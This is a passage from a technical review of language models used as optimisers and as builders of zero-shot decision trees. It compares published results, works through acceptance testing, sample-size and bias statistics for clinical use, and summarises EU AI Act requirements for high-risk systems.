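When a language model and another method take turns, the usual argument is that the language model should go first, because its prior is most useful before there are any results. Edwards and colleagues followed this order in AssayLoop, where a language model chose the first three batches of genes and AssayFormer chose the other seven. They gave the language model three batches because this worked best on 20 validation screens, which were separate from the 20 test screens. AssayLoop found 27.7% of all hits after testing about 5% of the genes.

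The language model's choices suit the opening rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro's batches covered fewer biological pathways than AssayFormer's, and this narrower focus is efficient while the obvious candidates last but leaves less to find later. AssayLoop's score also depended on which language model went first. It was 5.67 with Gemini, 5.27 with GLM-5.1 and 5.05 with a 27-billion-weight Qwen model that the researchers had trained to choose genes. The Qwen score rose to 5.23 after they trained the model specifically to choose genes that would help AssayFormer in later rounds.

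On their 105 software tasks, Srinivasan and Menzies found it better for the language model to go second. In SNAP2, the classical learner EZR looks up the first ten rows and the language model chooses the last ten. They compared SNAP2 with two published designs in which the model first writes configurations in one reply and EZR then searches from them.

| Method | Order | Datasets in the top tier | Model calls per search | Tokens per search |
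|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAP2 | EZR, then model | 85% | 5 | 19,000 |
| SNAP | Model, after four random rows | 75% | 8 | 26,000 |
| BS_LLM | Model, then EZR | 74% | 1 | 1,800 |
| EZR | No model | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| SYNTHCORE | Model, then EZR | 70% | 1 | 2,000 |

Srinivasan and Menzies conclude that the order explains the eleven-point gap between SNAP2 and BS_LLM. But SNAP2 calls the model five times, with new results each time, and BS_LLM calls it once, so the extra calls could explain the gap just as well. They also thought of SNAP2 after seeing how EZR and SNAP had done on the same 105 datasets, so new datasets would be a fairer test. SNAP2's absolute gain over EZR is modest. On a scale where 0% is the median row of a table and 100% the best row, SNAP2 averaged 75.8% and EZR 73.0%.

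The two results need not conflict. Gene names carry a lot of information before any experiment, but AssayFormer, which was trained on earlier screens, used results better than any language model did, so it made sense for AssayFormer to finish. EZR has no such training, and the names of a particular database's or compiler's settings are less informative about their best values. Ten well-chosen measurements may then be more useful to the language model than its prior alone. A developer can likewise ask which method has the better prior and which makes better use of results.

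### Limiting the harm of a bad prior

The simplest safeguard is to check every output. SNAP2's program rejects any value outside the allowed range and sends the faulty reply back to the model for correction. It then replaces each valid proposal with the nearest row in the table, which requires a finite list of candidates but ensures that it cannot run an impossible configuration. LMABO uses the upper confidence bound rule instead when the model's reply is invalid. None of these checks catches a poor choice within the allowed range.

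Giving the model a fixed share of the trials limits how many it can waste. A 30% share of a 30-trial search puts about nine trials at risk, and AssayLoop exposes 300 of its 1,000 genes to the language model's mistakes. But Centaur's result at 80% shows that the remaining trials don't always make up for those mistakes, because the optimiser may follow the model into a poor region. A GP would probably be affected less than CMA-ES, since a real measurement in a poor region lowers its estimate of that region without narrowing its search. Chang and colleagues' method reduces the model's influence as results accumulate by giving the GP a growing share of the trials.

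LABO discounts the language model's predictions according to how well they have matched real results. This is least reliable at the start, when the program has only three real results from which to estimate ρ. Three pairs can easily show a strong relationship by chance, and if ρ is too high, the program accepts more predictions without testing them.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues also prove a bound on LABO's cumulative regret, which is the sum over all rounds of the gap between the best possible result and the result at the chosen point. Under their assumptions and for standard kernels, this sum grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average gap shrinks towards zero.

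The researchers write that their analysis makes no structural assumptions about the language model, but their proof assumes that its predictions and the remaining error δ are independent draws from two GPs with known kernels. A model that is accurate about ordinary settings and badly wrong about the ones it rates highest would break that assumption. The proof also uses a standard result that requires a real measurement in every round, even for rounds in which LABO collected only a prediction. A prediction gives no information about δ at that point, so this step needs a better justification.

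Even a fully sound bound of this kind describes long searches and leaves its constants unspecified, so a chemist with enough reagent for thirty reactions could not use it to work out how many might be wasted by following a misleading model.

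## Deciding whether to use the method where errors are costly

An experimenter measures an optimiser's suggestion before relying on it. If a language model proposes a poor learning rate, the training run scores poorly and the developer loses one trial. A decision tree's individual predictions get no such check. If a zero-shot tree classifies a sick patient as healthy, the nurse sends the patient home, and nobody may trace the mistake to the tree. But because the tree is a fixed set of rules, a clinic can test it on past patients before using it, like any other predictor.

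An optimiser needs the same strict treatment when a trial can do harm, for instance when the trial sets a drug dose or the temperature of a reactor. The program has to enforce the safe limits itself, and a person should approve any trial that could hurt someone.

Even when the trials are harmless, the developer should score the winning configuration again, on data not used in the search, before putting it into use. Suppose a search tries 30 configurations that are all equally good, and chance moves each measured score by about one percentage point. The best of the 30 scores will then be about two points too high.

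### An acceptance procedure

For a tree, or for an optimiser whose trials can do harm, a developer can work through eight steps.

1. Write down the decision that the output will change and what each kind of error costs.
2. Fix the pass marks.
3. Choose simple baselines, including the option of treating everyone the same way.
4. Test on cases that the language model cannot have seen in training.
5. Run the masking test to see how much the names contribute, the permuted-feedback test if the system learns from results, and a calibration check if anyone will act on its probabilities.
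6. Repeat the tests with several runs, wordings of the prompt and versions of the model.
7. Compare error rates between the groups of people whom the decisions affect.
8. Decide how to monitor the system and what to use if it fails.

The first three steps come before any testing because a developer who has seen the results can easily talk themselves into a lower pass mark or a weaker baseline.

### Costs, pass marks and baselines

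A decision tree can have high accuracy and still make the most costly errors. Carrasco and colleagues tested their step-by-step procedure on medical records of people with and without liver damage. Ordinary trees grown from 4 to 32 labelled cases had an accuracy of 0.88 and an average F1 of 0.47. A tree that calls everyone healthy would get the same figures, so the ordinary trees probably missed every patient with liver damage. The zero-shot tree had an F1 of 0.63, so it must have found some of them, but its accuracy was only 0.83, and a clinic choosing by accuracy would have rejected it.

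Users can set a pass mark for a tree by judging how bad each kind of error is. In an invented example, a clinic wants a tree that flags patients for a specialist, and one patient in ten has the condition. The doctors judge that missing one case is as bad as making 29 unnecessary referrals, and the specialist can handle a tree that wrongly flags up to 20% of the patients who are well. Among 1,000 patients, 900 are well, so referring everyone leads to 900 unnecessary referrals. A tree at the 20% limit leads to 180, so it is better than referring everyone if it misses fewer than (900 − 180) / 29, or about 25, of the 100 true cases. The clinic therefore requires a sensitivity (the share of true cases caught) of at least about 75%.

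Making the same decision for everyone is often a surprisingly strong baseline. In a well-known set of 1,000 German loans, 700 count as good, so approving every applicant would have been right about 70% of the time. On the same data, Carrasco and colleagues' zero-shot trees were right 33% of the time at depth three, 50% at depth five and 56% at depth seven.

The most favourable result for zero-shot trees also depends on the choice of baseline. On the private pain data, they scored an F1 of about 0.6, against 0.45 for the data-driven tree. Knauer and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression with at most four columns, which is about as easy to read as a tree. It scored 0.59, so most of the zero-shot trees' lead came from the weakness of the data-driven tree.

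The baseline's settings need the same care for optimisers. Chan and Mora Jimenez cut TPE's random starting trials from the default of ten to five, so TPE used its model to choose 15 of the 20 trials instead of 10.

### Whether 48 cases out of 60 is enough

The clinic in the illustrative case now tests its tree on 600 past patients. The tree wrongly flags 81 of the 540 who are well, or 15% (95% interval 12% to 18%), so it meets the 20% limit.

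The tree also catches 48 of the 60 patients with the condition, a sensitivity of 80%. This looks like a pass, but the 60 patients are only a sample. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, contains every true sensitivity p that satisfies

|0.80 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / 60).

The confidence interval for the tree's sensitivity runs from 68% to 88%. The true sensitivity could easily be 70%, so the clinic has not shown that the tree catches at least 75% of cases. To show that with 60 cases, the tree would have to catch at least 52. A tree with a true sensitivity of 80% would do so only about one time in eight.

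If the tree keeps catching 80%, the number of cases that lifts the bottom of the interval to 75% is

n = 1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / (0.80 − 0.75)² ≈ 288.

A tree with a true sensitivity of 80% will catch less than 80% of the cases about half the time, so it has only about a 50% chance of passing, even with 290 cases. The table shows how the test improves with more cases.

| Patients with the condition | Patients to test if one in ten has it | 95% interval if the tree catches 80% | Chance that a tree with a true sensitivity of 80% passes |
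|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 600 | 68% to 88% | 13% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 71% to 87% | 19% |
| 290 | 2,900 | 75% to 84% | about 50% |
| 560 | 5,600 | 76% to 83% | about 80% |

These numbers weaken the case for using zero-shot trees in medicine. A language model's knowledge helps most when there are fewer than a few dozen labelled cases, but showing that a tree is safe can take hundreds. A clinic with 290 confirmed cases and 2,600 other patients has far more data than ordinary methods usually need to match a zero-shot tree. It should fit a small tree or a logistic regression to part of that data and compare it with the zero-shot tree. One advantage of the zero-shot tree is that building it uses no labelled cases, so all of them can be used to test it.

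A clinic can need far fewer cases if its pass mark is further from the tree's real performance. If missing a case were only as bad as ten unnecessary referrals, the tree would have to catch 28% of cases to beat referring everyone, and 60 cases would be more than enough to show that it does.

### Making the test resemble real use

A tree can be tested under conditions that differ from those in which it is used. In the pain data, some columns had no value for up to 30% of patients, and Knauer and colleagues filled each gap from the ten most similar patients before applying the trees. A nurse with a printed tree cannot do that, so the clinic needs a simple rule for missing values, such as always following the branch that leads to a referral, and has to test the tree with that rule.

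Missing outcomes are harder to correct for. Only 82 of the 124 patients enrolled in the pain study answered the follow-up six months later. If the patients who recovered were less likely to answer, the sample contains too many bad outcomes, and the tree's error rates in the clinic will differ from those in the test.

The definition of the outcome also needs checking. In the knee data, a change in cartilage thickness counted as abnormal if it was more than one standard deviation from the average of 13 healthy people. With so few people, the boundary is uncertain. Knauer and colleagues chose this outcome as a possible early sign of osteoarthritis, so a tree that predicts it well may still predict the disease poorly.

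The 2024 TRIPOD+AI checklist lists 27 items that a study of any clinical prediction model should report, including the source of the patients, the treatment of missing data, and performance with confidence intervals, also for important subgroups. It sets no threshold that a model must meet. An older rule of thumb asks for at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it when testing an existing model, but in the illustrative case 100 would be too few. Knauer and colleagues state that their methods and their models for the two private datasets are not validated for clinical use.

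### Runs that differ and models that change

A clinic that will use one fixed decision tree from a language model needs evidence only that this tree works. If it plans to build a new tree for every disease without testing each one, it needs strong evidence that the procedure reliably produces good trees.

Picking the best of several trees makes the two claims harder to tell apart. On the knee data, GPT-4o's best tree had an F1 of 0.83, while its median was 0.66. On the pain data, Claude's best tree had an F1 of 0.75, while its median was 0.62. Part of each gap is due to which patients happened to be in the test set. A developer who generates twenty trees and keeps the best one therefore has to test it again on new patients.

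Repeating a request shows how much the model's answers vary, but not whether they are right. For each trial, Chan and Mora Jimenez drew three proposals from DeepSeek and ran the one closest to the other two. This protects against a single odd proposal, but they point out that it cannot correct a bias that all three share. A developer can learn more by changing the prompt, for example by reordering the columns, replacing "body mass index" with "BMI", or giving glucose in another unit. If the tree's thresholds change by more than a unit conversion requires, they are unreliable.

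The company behind a hosted model can also change it. Gupta and colleagues reran the gene-selection agent BioDiscoveryAgent with its published code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but could not reproduce the published numbers of hits.

| | IL2 | IFNG | Carnevale | Sanchez |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published hits | 68.0 | 87.4 | 39.6 | 60.7 |
| Hits in the rerun | 59.4 | 78.8 | 43.8 | 31.6 |

Gupta and colleagues suspect that updates to the model caused the difference, but they did not test this. The gaps on the first three screens are small enough to be chance, but on Sanchez the agent found about half the published number. An update is a plausible cause, because Anthropic released two versions under the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, in June and October. A difference in settings could also explain it.

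A new version of the language model affects a decision tree only if someone rebuilds the tree, because the clinic keeps the one it tested. An optimiser calls the model at every step, so an update could change its behaviour partway through a search. If the company offers dated versions, the developer should name one in every request and record it with the prompt and the reply. An open-weight model avoids the problem because the developer keeps a copy.

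Before a company withdraws a model version, the developer needs to compare it with its successor. Chan and Mora Jimenez's choice test is a quick way to do this, and it also works on hosted models, so the developer can replay logged decisions with both versions. If the new version's proposals differ from the old version's by more than the old version's replies vary among themselves, the developer needs to repeat the acceptance tests.

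### Bias in the rules

A language model learns from text that contains prejudices, and those prejudices can become rules in a tree it generates. Carrasco and colleagues say this can happen through the choice of columns, the thresholds and the probabilities, but they did not measure bias in any of their trees.

The choice of columns is the easiest to inspect because a reader can see every test in the tree. The German loan data include the applicant's age, a code that combines sex and marital status, and whether the applicant is a foreign worker. A developer can leave these protected attributes out of the prompt, but other columns can stand in for them. Time in the current job, for instance, is shorter on average for people who have taken leave to raise children, who are mostly women. A test on that column looks like a reasonable check for steady income, and a reader cannot tell from the tree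 how many more women than men it rejects.

A protected attribute such as age can also be medically relevant. One test in Carrasco and colleagues' diabetes tree is whether the patient is 25 or younger, which is sensible because diabetes is rarer in young people. But a tree that classifies everyone in that age group as non-diabetic without checking their glucose will miss every young patient with the disease.

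Thresholds can be right for one population and wrong for another. The American Diabetes Association has advised testing adults with other risk factors for diabetes from a body mass index of 25, but from 23 if they are Asian American. A language model that writes a single threshold will probably choose one common in its training text, such as 25 or 30, and the tree will then miss more Asian patients. High accuracy on test data may not reveal this. Carrasco and colleagues' diabetes data come entirely from women of Pima heritage in Arizona, so their accuracy of 0.75 is no evidence about men or other populations.

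Stereotyped probabilities do the most damage in a tree built without labelled data. Suppose 70% of foreign workers and 70% of other loan applicants repay, but the model estimates 45% for foreign workers and 80% for the others. In the step-by-step procedure, the two branches have Gini impurities of 0.495 and 0.32, with a harmonic mean of 0.39. The impurity without the split is 0.42, so the split wrongly appears to be an improvement. If the tree stops there, it rejects every foreign worker, although 70% of them would have repaid. With labelled cases, CART would measure almost no gain from the split.

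Checking for unequal treatment means comparing error rates between groups, which again takes many cases. Suppose the clinic's tree caught 35 of 40 true cases among patients under 65 (88%) and 13 of 20 among older patients (65%). The interval for the older group runs from 43% to 82%. Even if the tree worked equally well for both groups, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. So the clinic cannot tell whether the tree is worse at catching cases in older patients. If the 75% requirement applies to each group separately, the clinic needs hundreds of cases in each. Until it has them, it could refer all older patients or use the tree only for younger ones.

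### Monitoring and a fallback

A clinic normally learns the true diagnosis only for the patients it refers. If it calculates the tree's sensitivity from those patients alone, the result is always 100%, because the patients the tree missed were not referred.

The share of patients flagged is not a reliable way to detect a fall in sensitivity. In the illustrative case, the tree flags 215 of every 1,000 patients, of whom 80 have the condition. If its sensitivity fell from 80% to 60%, perhaps because a new thermometer reads slightly low, it would flag 195, a drop that a busy clinic would hardly notice.

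The clinic can instead give the full examination to a random sample of the patients whom the tree did not flag. About 2.5% of these patients have the condition if the tree's sensitivity is 80%, and 5% if it has fallen to 60%. A sample of 100 would contain two or three cases at 80% sensitivity and five at 60%, a difference too small to tell the two apart reliably. A sample of 500 would contain about 13 and 25. If the clinic stops using the tree when a sample of 500 contains 19 or more cases, it will stop unnecessarily about 6% of the time when sensitivity is still 80%, and will detect a fall to 60% about 90% of the time.

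The clinic also has to choose a fallback in advance. It could refer everyone, if the specialist can take them for a few weeks, or return to its previous rule. When the language model is used as an optimiser, the fallback is to return to the last setting that passed its tests and use a standard optimiser for any further search.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Developers in the European Union will also have to satisfy the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, if their system counts as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. As of December 2026, the requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them.

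| Systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses on the Act's own list, such as CV sorting, credit scoring and emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that need an outside assessment under EU safety law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A system already in use before these dates has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. Rebuilding a tree with a new language model might count as a significant change.

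Most optimisers will probably fall outside these rules. Under the 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that only improves performance or efficiency is not a safety component of a product unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An optimiser that tunes a chemical plant for yield could therefore be exempt, but not if it could push a reactor past its safe temperature.

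The Act may apply even to a simple tree. Its preamble excludes systems whose rules were written solely by people, but a language model wrote this tree. The exclusion might still apply if a doctor revised and approved every rule, and a printed tree that a nurse applies by hand may not be an AI system at all. A developer should get legal advice before relying on either argument.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy throughout its life, but gives no number. The provider must declare the level and the metric in the instructions for use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity. Technical standards should eventually fill in the details, but only one, on quality management, has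 appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. Until the others are published, developers have to justify their own accuracy thresholds. The clinic in the illustrative case would have to declare its 80% figure and should add that it is based on 60 cases.

This duty means that a developer can build a zero-shot tree without data but cannot lawfully sell it for a high-risk use without testing it. Article 10 also sets rules for data, which apply only to the test data when a system does not involve training a model. A zero-shot tree seems to be such a system, although a regulator could argue that the language model's own training counts. The test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative (Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*). Under paragraph 4 of *Article 10*, they must also reflect the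 place and setting of use, so a test on Pima women would not be enough for a clinic in Lisbon.

Checking for bias may require sensitive data such as ethnicity. A new Article 4a allows providers to process such data when they cannot detect the bias in any other way, such as by using anonymised data. They must delete the data afterwards and may not pass them to anyone else. A developer can meet this last condition by checking a finished tree on the clinic's own computers, but probably not by sending patients' records to a hosted language model for classification.

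Under the amended Article 25, if the language model is part of a high-risk system, its supplier and the system's developer must also agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will get. The developer could use this agreement to ask for advance notice of new versions. The agreement matters most for systems that call the model while they run, since a finished decision tree no longer needs the model.

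Article 14, which the 2026 amendments left unchanged, requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, and override or stop it. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, they must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A readable tree makes oversight easier because a nurse can see which test sent a patient home. But people can also follow a readable tree that is wrong, such as the one that swapped the party names.

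Another law firm, DLA Piper, advises organisations to record and analyse every override. If nurses keep overruling the same branch of a tree, its threshold may be wrong for their patients. An override shows only that the nurse disagreed, so the clinic has to follow up those patients to find out whether the nurse or the tree was right.
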